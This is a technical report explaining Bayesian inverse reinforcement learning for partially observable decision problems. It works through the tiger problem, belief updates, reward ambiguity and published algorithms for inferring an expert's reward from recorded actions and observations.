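# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for partially observable decision problems, with known models and from recorded data alone

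## What is being inferred, and who can see what?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goals that would make recorded behaviour sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives a machine a reward, a number that scores each thing it does, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown and must be inferred from the behaviour. The expert is the person, animal or machine whose behaviour is on record, and the analyst is whoever tries to infer the reward.

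The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, in a statement that Choi and Kim (2011) reproduce in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body, the task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Sensory inputs need not reveal the true state of the world, but Choi and Kim point out that most of the algorithms that followed assumed an expert who sees that state in full. A doctor who treats a patient before the diagnosis sees only a fever and a blood test, and has to guess at the disease.

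A recovered reward can explain what a person or an animal is trying to achieve, and it can help a machine imitate a skilled performer. Ng and Russell named both uses in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The reward can also carry over to a new setting where a copied rule of behaviour would fail. Arora and Doshi explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that even a change in how reliably actions work can make a learned rule useless and leave the reward intact.

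### Choosing when the state is visible

The standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set S of states of the world and a set A of actions. A transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R gives the immediate reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

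A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it needs to take account only of the current state. The usual yardstick for a policy is its expected discounted return, the average value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, offer a concrete reading of γ: the sum equals the total reward to expect if the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step.

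The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), where V(s) is the highest Q-value available in s.

The definition looks circular, because Q refers to V and V to Q. With γ below 1, though, the equations have exactly one solution, and a computer can reach it by starting from any guess and applying them over and over. An optimal expert always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The analyst works in the other direction and looks for an R whose Q-values put the recorded actions at or near the top. (Many rewards pass that test, including a reward of zero everywhere.)

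### Choosing on a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the decision-maker cannot see. After each action the decision-maker receives an observation that bears on the state without settling it. Choi and Kim define a POMDP as a tuple of eight parts:

⟨S, A, Z, T, O, R, b₀, γ⟩

S, A, T, R and γ are as before. Z is the set of possible observations. O(s′, a, z) is the probability of observing z after action a leads to state s′, and b₀(s) is the probability that the process starts in state s. T, O and b₀ together are the dynamics, and R describes what the expert wants.

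Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy problem that has become a standard test case. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent can open either door or listen. It receives a reward of 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the agent hears it on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side otherwise. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

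An agent that acted only on the last sound would ignore everything it had heard before. It could use the full history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Instead, it can maintain a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given all past actions and observations.

Suppose that the belief is b, the agent takes action a, and then observes z. The update has three steps. The agent first works out where the action has probably left the world: the probability of s′, before any observation, is Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s). It then multiplies each of these numbers by O(s′, a, z), the probability of the observation in that state. Finally it divides by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

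b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(z | b, a)

The denominator is the total just mentioned, which is also the probability of making that observation. The formula is Bayes' theorem, applied at each step.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the first step changes nothing. The second step gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for the left door and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the right. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, puts the belief in "left" at 0.85. A second sound from the left gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 for the left door and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 for the right, and the belief rises to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right, the two products would have been equal and the belief would have returned to 0.5.

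The first step does matter in another example from Kaelbling and colleagues. A robot is in one of four squares in a row, and the third square is the goal. It knows that it is not on the goal and thinks the other three squares are equally likely. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. It then does not see the goal, which also counts as an observation. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth.

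In the tiger problem, the agent should listen again when the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and open the right-hand door when it is 0.97. At 0.85, opening that door yields an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. At 0.97, the average is about +6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, then open the other door. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five.

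An analyst can use the same arithmetic. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were only 10, opening the right-hand door at a belief of 0.85 would be worth +7, and there would be little reason to wait. If an expert listens again at that point, that is some evidence that they fear a much larger loss. Listening again at even odds would be weaker evidence, so the analyst needs to know what the expert believed when acting. The records don't contain that belief. The analyst has to reconstruct it by running the update on the recorded actions and observations, which requires the dynamics.

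The belief can stand in for the whole history because nothing else in the history helps to predict what comes next. In the tiger problem, each sound from the left multiplies the odds on "left" by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number, so the belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than the other. Three sounds from the left and two from the right, in any order, leave the same belief as a single sound from the left. In any POMDP, the current belief and the chosen action determine the expected reward, the probability of each possible next observation and the belief that would follow it. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic.

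It follows that a POMDP is an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, with Q-values

Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_z P(z | b, a) V(b′)

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation z. Information needs no reward of its own in this equation. Listening costs 1 and changes nothing in the world, and its whole value lies in the better choices that b′ allows. The price of the reformulation is that beliefs form a continuum, even with two doors, which makes the Q-values much harder to compute.

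Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so the expected reward is the true one. An expert with a wrong model would still choose by the same equation, but its beliefs and expected rewards would not match the facts.

### Three ways to lack information

"Partial observability" is ambiguous in this literature. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) uses it as a heading both for experts who cannot see the state and for learners who cannot properly see the expert.

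A doctor who has not yet made a diagnosis is an expert who cannot see the state, which here is the patient's disease. The chart lists the test results and treatments, so an analyst who reads it later has the same observations the doctor had, and cannot see the disease either. Given the dynamics, the analyst can reconstruct the doctor's belief at each step.

In other problems, the expert has a clear view but the analyst does not. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) gives the example of a robot that must learn to sort onions on a processing line by watching a person do it. Objects block the robot's view part of the time, and its sensors misread some of the rest. Osa and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot must infer the preferences of patrolling robots to plan a route around them, but can watch only part of their circuit. In these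 cases, the analyst must fill gaps in the demonstrations (the recorded sequences of what the expert saw and did) but does not have to model the expert's beliefs.

The expert may also have seen something that the data do not record. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the data set omits blood pressure, a conventional analysis would conclude that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors choose badly, although they all chose well. Benac and colleagues distinguish this from partial observation, where the decision-maker lacks the information too. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists who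 estimate preferences from choices start by assuming that the individual sees more than the economist does, which is why someone who follows a fixed rule can look random to an outside observer.

The distinction affects how an analyst should interpret a surprising action. Suppose a doctor gives an antibiotic to a patient who turns out to have a virus. If the doctor could not see the disease, the antibiotic may have been a good bet given the evidence. If the analyst's view is poor, the recorded entry may be wrong. If the chart is incomplete, the doctor may have noticed an unrecorded symptom that would explain the choice. Real data sets can have all three problems at once, and methods exist for estimating how much went unrecorded. From here on, this report considers experts who cannot see the state. It starts by assuming that the record contains everything the expert did see.

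### Probabilities over rewards

Even a complete record is consistent with several rewards, so Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a probability distribution over rewards rather than choosing one. The analyst computes this distribution from a prior and a likelihood.

The prior is the probability that the analyst gives to each possible reward before looking at the behaviour. Suppose the analyst knows everything about the tiger problem except the penalty for opening the tiger's door, and considers only two values for it, 10 and 100. With no reason to favour either, the analyst gives each a probability of one half. Realistic rewards have many unknown numbers, and the prior covers all their combinations. It can include existing knowledge, for instance that doctors do not want their patients to die. When there are few demonstrations, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

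The likelihood of a reward is the probability of the recorded behaviour if that reward is the true one. To compute it, the analyst needs a rule that links Q-values to action probabilities. The rule has to allow for mistakes, because otherwise a single slip by the expert would permanently exclude the true reward. Suppose the rule implies that, at a belief of 0.85, an expert who stands to lose 100 will listen again with probability 0.9, and one who stands to lose 10 will do so with probability 0.2. If the record contains one such action, these probabilities are the likelihoods of the two losses. For a longer record, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of all the actions, each at the belief the expert held at the time.

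The posterior is the distribution over rewards once the analyst has taken the behaviour into account. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula, which is Bayes' theorem again, with R for the reward and D for the demonstrations:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

For the tiger this means comparing 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The cost of 100 now has a probability of 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, which would rise to about 0.95 if the expert listened again at the same belief. The analyst's beliefs are easy to confuse with the expert's. The expert is uncertain about the tiger and learns from sounds, while the analyst is uncertain about the expert's reward and learns from the expert's actions.

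With two candidate rewards, computing the posterior takes one division. With ten unknown numbers in the reward, P(D) becomes a sum over every possible combination of them, which is usually infeasible to compute directly. Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, avoids computing P(D) by drawing samples from the posterior. In its simplest form, the computer starts from some reward and proposes a random change. If the prior times the likelihood is higher for the new reward, the computer moves there. If it is lower, the computer moves with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old, and otherwise stays where it is for that step. P(D) is the same for both rewards, so it cancels. In the long run, the computer spends time at each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. In the tiger example, after one act of listening, a proposed move from 100 to 10 succeeds with probability 0.10 / 0.45,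 about 0.22, and a move back always succeeds. If the computer proposes a switch at every step, it ends up spending 82% of its time at 100, which matches the posterior probability of 100. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this way of inferring rewards in 2007, according to *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The method is slow because the computer has to work out the Q-values for each proposed reward before it can accept or reject it.

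"Offline" means that the demonstrations are a fixed set, and the analyst can neither try out actions in the environment nor go back to the expert. This excludes active inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which the analyst chooses a starting state and asks the expert for a demonstration from there, picking each request to be as informative about the reward as possible. An analyst working from a hospital archive can't make such requests, and usually also lacks the third item on Russell's list, the model of the environment. Without a record of how often the test errs or how fast the disease progresses, the analyst has to learn the dynamics from the same charts used to infer the reward, and those charts cover only what the doctors did. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026),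 which concerns the forward problem of learning to act from fixed data, warns that a learned model may become unreliable outside the states and actions in the data. For example, if experts always wait for a lead of two before opening a door, the data don't show what happens to someone who opens one sooner.

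## Why is a reward harder to recover when the expert cannot see the state?

Choi and Kim name two difficulties. The first, which affects all inverse reinforcement learning, is that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. The second comes from the hidden state. To confirm that a proposed reward makes the expert's policy optimal, the analyst would have to compare that policy with infinitely many others, at infinitely many beliefs.

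### Different rewards, same behaviour

In the simplest case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An expert whose rewards are -2 for listening, 20 for the prize and -200 for the tiger should behave exactly like one whose rewards are -1, 10 and -100.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is harder to spot. The analyst assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and adds

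γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. A state's potential comes in when the process arrives there and goes out again at the next step, so over a whole run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. That remainder is the same whatever the expert does.

In the tiger problem with the discount factor of 0.75 that Choi and Kim use, potential-based shaping can change the rewards without changing the expert's behaviour. Suppose "tiger on the left" has a potential of 4 and "tiger on the right" has a potential of 0. Listening then has a reward of −2 when the tiger is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The reward for opening either door, after which the tiger's position is random, falls by 2.5 if the tiger was on the left and rises by 1.5 if it was on the right. The behaviour stays the same even though the new rewards seem to show a dislike of tigers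 on the left. If the expert gives "left" a probability of p, the Q-value of every action falls by 4p, so the ranking of the actions is unchanged at every belief.

The ambiguity remains even if the expert makes mistakes. Suppose the expert sees the state and follows a softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that the analyst can then choose any value for each state and find exactly one reward that produces both those values and the observed behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that more data would not help, because all these rewards generate records with the same distribution. One of them is the logarithm of each action's probability, which only restates the behaviour, according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement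 Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). When the expert acts on beliefs, the reward for a belief must be an average of the rewards for the states. This usually rules out the log-probability reward but still allows shaping by state, as in the tiger example.

Rewards that are not equivalent to one another can also lead to the same optimal behaviour. Suppose listening has a reward of −1, the prize has a reward of 10, and the expert always waits for a lead of two sounds before opening a door. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were below about 34, it would be better to open a door at a lead of one. If it were above about 164, it would be better to wait for a lead of three. Any penalty in between produces the same actions. An expert who sometimes made mistakes would reveal more, because mistakes that lose more reward should be rarer than those that lose less.

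### Checking that a policy is optimal

If the expert could see the tiger, there would be two states and three actions, and therefore nine policies. Ng and Russell showed that instead of comparing all nine, the analyst can check that no other action has a higher Q-value than the expert's action in each state, which takes four inequalities here.

When the tiger is hidden, an expert can open a door once one side leads by one, two, three or any other number of growls, or follow some more complicated rule. The analyst also has to compare policies at every belief. If the expert waits for a lead of two, for example, a penalty of only 10 for opening the tiger's door would be consistent with listening at even odds but not with listening again at a belief of 0.85.

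Choi and Kim replace the infinite set of comparisons with a finite one. They first assume that the analyst has the expert's complete policy. For example, engineers may have written the rules of a spoken dialogue system by hand without stating a reward. The policy is a finite-state controller, a set of nodes. Each node has an action and, for every possible observation, an arrow to the next node. The tiger expert needs five nodes, one for each lead from two on the left to two on the right, and only ever holds five beliefs: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97.

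Once the controller is fixed, its value is a weighted sum of the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.75, the tiger expert listens 3.227 times, finds the prize 0.749 times and meets the tiger 0.0233 times, on average and with later events discounted. The value is

3.227 × (−1) + 0.749 × 10 + 0.0233 × (−100) = 1.93

For an expert who opens at a lead of one, the three counts are 2.286, 1.457 and 0.257. The requirement that the first policy be at least as good as the second is therefore a linear inequality in the three rewards. (The lower limit of 34 on the penalty comes from this inequality.)

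The remaining step is to choose which alternatives to compare with the expert's policy. Choi and Kim offer three ways to do this and illustrate them with a controller that has two nodes, two actions and two observations.

The most direct way is to let the expert deviate once and then return to the old policy. A deviation is defined by the node where it happens (2 choices), the action taken (2 choices) and the next node for each of the two observations (2 × 2 choices), which gives 16 alternatives.

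The dynamic programming update produces 8 new nodes, one for every combination of an action and next nodes (2 × 4). The 16 alternatives reduce to these 8 because the value of a deviation doesn't depend on the node at which the expert deviates, so the 16 include each of the 8 twice. Hansen proved in 1998 that if a controller is not optimal, this update improves it at some belief without making it worse at any other.

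The witness theorem of Kaelbling and colleagues reduces the number of combinations to try to 4. It guarantees that if a useful node for an action is missing, changing a single arrow on one of the existing nodes for that action improves the result at some belief, so the method need not change several arrows at once. Each of the two nodes has two arrows, and each arrow has one other node to point to. If the expert never takes a certain action, there is no existing node to change, and the method has to try the full set of combinations for that action.

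The saving is trivial here, but the first two counts grow exponentially with the number of observations. The table gives these counts for the five problems on which Choi and Kim tested their algorithms.

| Problem | States | Actions | Observations | One-step deviations | Dynamic programming | Witness theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 3 | 2 | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| 1d Maze | 4 | 2 | 2 | 54 | 18 | 12 |
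| 5×5 Grid World | 25 | 4 | 9 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 4 | 11 | 4.63 × 10¹⁵ | 2.57 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 |
| Rock Sample | 129 | 8 | 2 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |

The maze is the row of four squares from the previous section. In the grid world, the agent sees only the walls next to it. In Heaven/Hell, one of two places gives a reward and the other a penalty, and the agent must visit a priest to learn which is which. In Rock Sample, a rover with a noisy sensor decides which rocks to collect. Only the method based on the witness theorem solved Heaven/Hell, and it took about six seconds.

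### Choosing one reward

Many rewards satisfy the inequalities. Choi and Kim choose among them with a linear program, following Ng and Russell:

maximise over R: Σ_n Σ_b Σ_m [V(n, b) − V_new(m, b)] − λ Σ_s,a |R(s, a)|

subject to V(n, b) ≥ V_new(m, b) for all n, b and m, and |R(s, a)| ≤ R_max

Here n runs over the expert's nodes, b over the beliefs that the expert holds at that node, and m over the new nodes. The bracket is the margin by which the expert's policy outperforms an alternative. The second term favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most places, and λ sets how strongly it does so. The limit R_max prevents the program from raising the margin just by scaling up all the rewards.

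The zero reward has a margin of zero, so it is chosen only when λ is too large. Shaping, however, lowers both values in the bracket by the same amount, so the margin does not change. The choice between shaped versions of a reward therefore depends only on the preference for sparsity and the limit R_max, neither of which comes from the expert's behaviour.

In the tiger problem, for example, the linear program gave listening a reward of zero. After Choi and Kim transformed the result so that listening again had a reward of −1, the penalty was 100 and the prize was 5.68, compared with a true prize of 10. With that penalty and listening reward, 5.68 is the smallest prize for which waiting for a lead of two is still optimal. Linear programs tend to put their solutions on the edge of the permitted region, so the analyst gets an extreme member of the set rather than a typical one.

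Choi and Kim use the same example to argue against judging a reward by its numerical distance from the true one. A reward that gives 3.05 for listening and leaves the other two numbers unchanged is closer to the true reward (a distance of 5.73 against 6.10), but its best policy is different and has a value of 1.02 under the true reward instead of 1.93. They therefore find the best policy for the learned reward and measure that policy's value under the true reward.

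On that measure, the learned reward did as well as the true one in four of the five problems. In Rock Sample, the resulting policy fell 13.42 short of the expert's 21.11. The expert's policy was still optimal for the learned reward, but so was a much worse policy, which the solver returned.

Even in the successful cases, the learned reward function differs from the true one. In Heaven/Hell, the true function gives +1 for heaven and −1 for hell, while the learned one gives +1 for moves along the expert's route, first to the priest and then to heaven. The learned function reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it would presumably still reward walking to the priest's old location if the priest moved. In the maze, the expert always moves left from the goal, so the learned function rewards moving left there but not moving right, although the true function rewards both.

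The inequalities are necessary but not sufficient for the expert's policy to be optimal. They cover only the beliefs that the expert reaches, and they compare the policy only with alternatives built from the expert's own nodes. Suppose a doctor's protocol never includes a certain scan, and so has no step for a positive result. To evaluate ordering the scan, an analyst has to assume that the doctor would continue with one of the existing steps, which may waste the result. A reward that makes the scan well worth ordering can therefore satisfy every inequality.

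### When there are only trajectories

Usually the analyst has recorded actions and observations, and no controller. Choi and Kim then reconstruct the belief at each step with the update formula and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

R(s, a) = α₁φ₁(s, a) + … + α_dφ_d(s, a)

The three counts in the tiger calculation are feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature under a policy. The analyst estimates the expert's totals by averaging over the trajectories. A policy's value is the sum of its totals, each multiplied by that feature's weight.

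The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, then solves the POMDP to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until the newest policy is about as good as the expert's, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

The three versions differ in how they choose the weights. MMV (max-margin between values) maximises the differences in value at all the beliefs in the trajectories, and counts any shortfall of the expert double. MMFE (max-margin between feature expectations) finds weights α, of length at most 1, that give the largest margin t over every earlier policy, so that α·μ_E ≥ α·μ(π) + t, where μ_E is the expert's totals and μ(π) is those of policy π. PRJ, the projection method, approximates the same step with simple geometry. MMFE and PRJ adapt Abbeel and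 Ng's 2004 work and keep its guarantee that if a policy's totals are close to the expert's, its value is close too, whatever the true weights are. The guarantee doesn't cover the reward behind the policy, which Choi and Kim can only "hope" resembles the expert's.

Each experiment used 2,000 trajectories. MMFE and PRJ matched the expert in every problem except Rock Sample, where they came close. MMV's performance depended heavily on the choice of features. In Rock Sample, with 11 well-chosen features, it reached 20.84 out of 21.11. With 1,024 features, one for each combination of state and action that the experiment covered, it ran for more than eight hours and scored −26.42, while MMFE reached 17.83 and PRJ 19.05. Across the experiments, solving POMDPs for intermediate rewards took 79% of the computing time on average.

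### Avoiding the POMDP

One way around this difficulty is to turn the problem into one with visible states before inferring the reward. Hussein, Begum and Petrik did this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations* for a robot that teaches children with autism to return a greeting or name an object. The hidden state is whether the child is complying. The robot can give a command, prompt the child, offer praise or end the session.

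Their "naive reduction" treats every combination of cues as a state. The greeting task has eight states, formed from gaze, speech and gesture. Their other method divides the belief into segments, for example at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% compliant, and treats each segment as a state. In both cases they then apply Ng and Russell's algorithm for visible states and use the resulting reward in the original POMDP. They trained the system on sessions in which a person controlled the robot and college students played the child, and tested it on four new participants. The table shows how often the robot chose the correct action.

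| Source of the reward | Greeting | Object naming |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim, dynamic programming | 87.5% | 80% |
| Choi and Kim, witness theorem | 89.6% | 65% |
| Written by hand | 91.6% | 85% |
| Belief segments | 93.75% | 85% |
| Naive reduction | 100% | 90% |

With the rewards from Choi and Kim's algorithms, the robot offered praise only when it was almost certain that the participant had complied, so it kept prompting people who had already answered. This is limited evidence, because the study had only four participants and two hidden states, and the task suits the naive reduction because a single response is nearly enough to identify the state. The reduction would fail in the tiger problem, where the expert listens again after a first sound from the left but opens a door after a second. An analyst who treated the sound as the state would see the expert act differently in what looks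 like the same situation. Dividing the belief into segments avoids this problem, but the number of segments grows exponentially with the number of hidden states.

### Larger problems and imperfect experts

The margin is also a questionable criterion when the demonstrations come from real people. Rawat and Rust note that it requires the demonstration to outperform every alternative by a fixed amount, but actual demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends margin methods when one reward is clearly better than the rest. Choi and Kim themselves suggested two replacements, the Bayesian approach and maximum entropy.

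Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, took the second route. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, added more tests and a simulated ground robot. Their method looks for a policy that collects the same feature totals as the expert and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure of randomness is causal entropy,

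H(σ) = Σ_t γᵗ E[−log P(A_t | S_t)]

where σ is the policy and A_t and S_t are the action and state at time t. It is "causal" because each action may depend on the past but not on the future. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the policy that maximises entropy plus reward under the current weights, and then lowers the weight of any feature that this policy collects more of than the expert did, and raises the others.

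The first of these steps is the hard one. With visible states it is a convex problem, so any local optimum is the best solution overall. With hidden states, the policy must treat all states that look alike in the same way. The equations then contain products of two unknowns: how often the agent is in a state, and how likely it is to take an action given what it observes. Djeumou and colleagues replace these products with linear approximations around the last solution, allow only a small change in the policy, and solve the resulting linear program. They then compute what the new policy actually achieves. If it is an improvement, they keep it and allow a larger change next time; if not, they discard it and allow a smaller one. This leads to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy.

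The analyst can also add a task specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter a bad state" or "stay off the gravel until you reach the goal". The learned policy must then satisfy this specification with at least the probability the analyst sets.

Djeumou and colleagues trained their algorithm on ten trajectories per problem. In a 14-square maze, they compared an expert who saw only nearby walls with one who saw everything. Switching to the all-seeing expert lowered performance by 57% for a learner without memory and by 18% for a learner with ten memory states. Adding a specification to avoid the trap squares removed most of the loss. These drops concern an expert who knows more than the learner, not an expert who cannot see the state. In a game called Avoid, where the agent must reach an exit without being detected, the algorithm learned the task only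 when it had a specification. A specification is useful for building a capable robot, but less so for discovering an expert's goal, because it supplies part of the goal in advance.

Djeumou and colleagues compared their planning step with SARSOP, a standard POMDP solver, with a one-hour limit. On a pursuit game with 36,361 states, their method found a policy and SARSOP found none. When they made the agent's movements less reliable in another game, SARSOP's time rose from 14 to 81 seconds and theirs from 10 to 13. SARSOP was often better on small problems. In the maze it earned 47.83 in a quarter of a second, against 39.24 for their policy without memory and 46.32 with ten memory states. All these figures are for planning with a known reward. Inferring a reward means repeating the planning step every time the weights change, although each round can start from the previous policy. The largest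 inference test used a ground robot, with 3,350 states and ten demonstrations by a human operator who often drove over gravel despite preferring the road. The robot learned to avoid gravel only when the method was given a specification. Djeumou and colleagues did not compare their method with Choi and Kim's algorithms, and like them assumed that the analyst knows the dynamics.

Two works reduce the computation by narrowing the problem. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) sets its task in a POMDP but learns from sequences of estimated states, on the grounds that full observation histories quickly become unmanageable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers only stopping problems, in which the expert gathers evidence until making a final choice, as in a single round of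 the tiger problem. In these problems, the analyst can infer the expert's costs without solving a POMDP or knowing how reliable the expert's observations were.

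## How does the Bayesian version assign probabilities to rewards?

A Bayesian analyst keeps the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour and weights each one by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the expert's actions. Choi and Kim's linear program instead returns a single reward, often an extreme member of that set. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the Bayesian method for experts who see the state. They argued that a typical record contains too little information to identify a single reward. In one of their four-state examples, a high reward at any one of three states would reasonably explain the same behaviour.

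### From states to beliefs

Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the expert. The expert tries to collect as much reward as possible, and is not, for instance, exploring. The expert also follows a policy that depends only on the current state, which lets the analyst multiply the probabilities of separate actions. For a single action, they propose

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Q is the Q-value under the reward R. The number β, which they write as α, expresses how far the analyst trusts the expert to choose well. Its usual name is the inverse temperature, after a similar formula in physics.

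When the state is hidden, the second assumption fails, because the tiger expert does different things after the same sound. It holds again once the belief takes the place of the state. Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, made this change. If the record D consists of actions a₁, a₂, … and observations z₁, z₂, …, the posterior is

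P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π_t [ exp(β Q_R(b_t, a_t)) / Σ_a exp(β Q_R(b_t, a)) ]

Here b_t is the expert's belief just before action a_t, Q_R is the Q-value under R, and Π_t is the product over all steps.

The full probability of the record also includes the probability of each observation, such as the 0.745 chance that a second sound comes from the left after a first one did. These numbers depend only on the dynamics. If the analyst knows the dynamics, they are the same for every reward and cancel. (An analyst who does not know the dynamics has to keep them, and must sample the dynamics along with the reward.)

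The method needs more complete data when it has to track beliefs. When states are visible, Bayesian inference works even if the record is partial or consists of scattered state-action pairs, which *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists among its advantages. When states are hidden, one missing test result leaves the analyst unsure of every belief that follows it.

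### The tiger's penalty, worked by hand

An expert in the tiger problem listens twice, hears the tiger on the left both times, and opens the right-hand door. The analyst knows that listening has a reward of −1 and the prize a reward of 10, and wants to know whether the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100 or 20. Each penalty has a prior probability of one half, and β is 0.3.

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the expert looks only one step ahead, so that the Q-value of an action is just its expected immediate reward. At even odds, opening either door is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 if the penalty is 100, and −5 if it is 20. Listening is worth −1 in both cases. Under the lower penalty, the probability of listening is therefore

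exp(−0.3) / [exp(−0.3) + 2 exp(−1.5)] = 0.741 / 1.187 = 0.62

Under the higher penalty, the probability of listening is very close to 1. The first act of listening therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a penalty of 100 by 1 / 0.62, or about 1.6. The table gives the same calculation for all three actions.

| Belief in "left" | Action | Probability if the penalty is 100 | Probability if it is 20 | Ratio |
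|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | listen | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 0.85 | listen | 0.84 | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| 0.97 | open right | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The product of the ratios is about 10, so the odds are 10 to 1 and the posterior probability of the higher penalty is 0.91.

Most of the evidence for the higher penalty comes from the second decision to listen. Without it, the odds would be only about 1.5 to 1. At a belief of 0.85, opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5 under the higher penalty and +5.5 under the lower one, so what the expert should do depends on the penalty. At the other two beliefs, the best action is the same under both penalties. The last action is slight evidence against the higher penalty, because an expert who stood to lose 100 would be a little more tempted to listen a third time.

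The odds depend on how far ahead the expert looks. If the expert plans for the long run with a discount factor of 0.75, the three ratios become 1.3, 2.9 and 0.8, and the odds fall to about 3 to 1. Such an expert knows that a second sound will help with the next choice, so under the lower penalty the probability of listening again at 0.85 rises from 0.12 to 0.33. Seeing the expert listen again is therefore less surprising. An analyst who wrongly assumed the expert was short-sighted would mistake some of this interest in information for fear of the tiger.

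### The temperature and the scale of the reward

When β is 0, the expert picks every action with equal probability, so the record is equally likely under every reward and the posterior equals the prior. As β grows, the expert's mistakes become rarer and each action gives more evidence about the reward. In the example with the short-sighted expert, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.03 reduces the odds from 10 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Raising it to 3 makes them nearly 300 million to 1, because an expert that reliable would almost never listen at 0.85 if the penalty were 20.

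The record doesn't determine β and the size of the rewards separately. Q-values are sums of rewards, so multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every Q-value by 10. Dividing β by 10 as well keeps the product βQ the same, and therefore the probability of every action. Makino and Takeuchi therefore treat an unknown β as a fixed β with an unknown scale for the reward.

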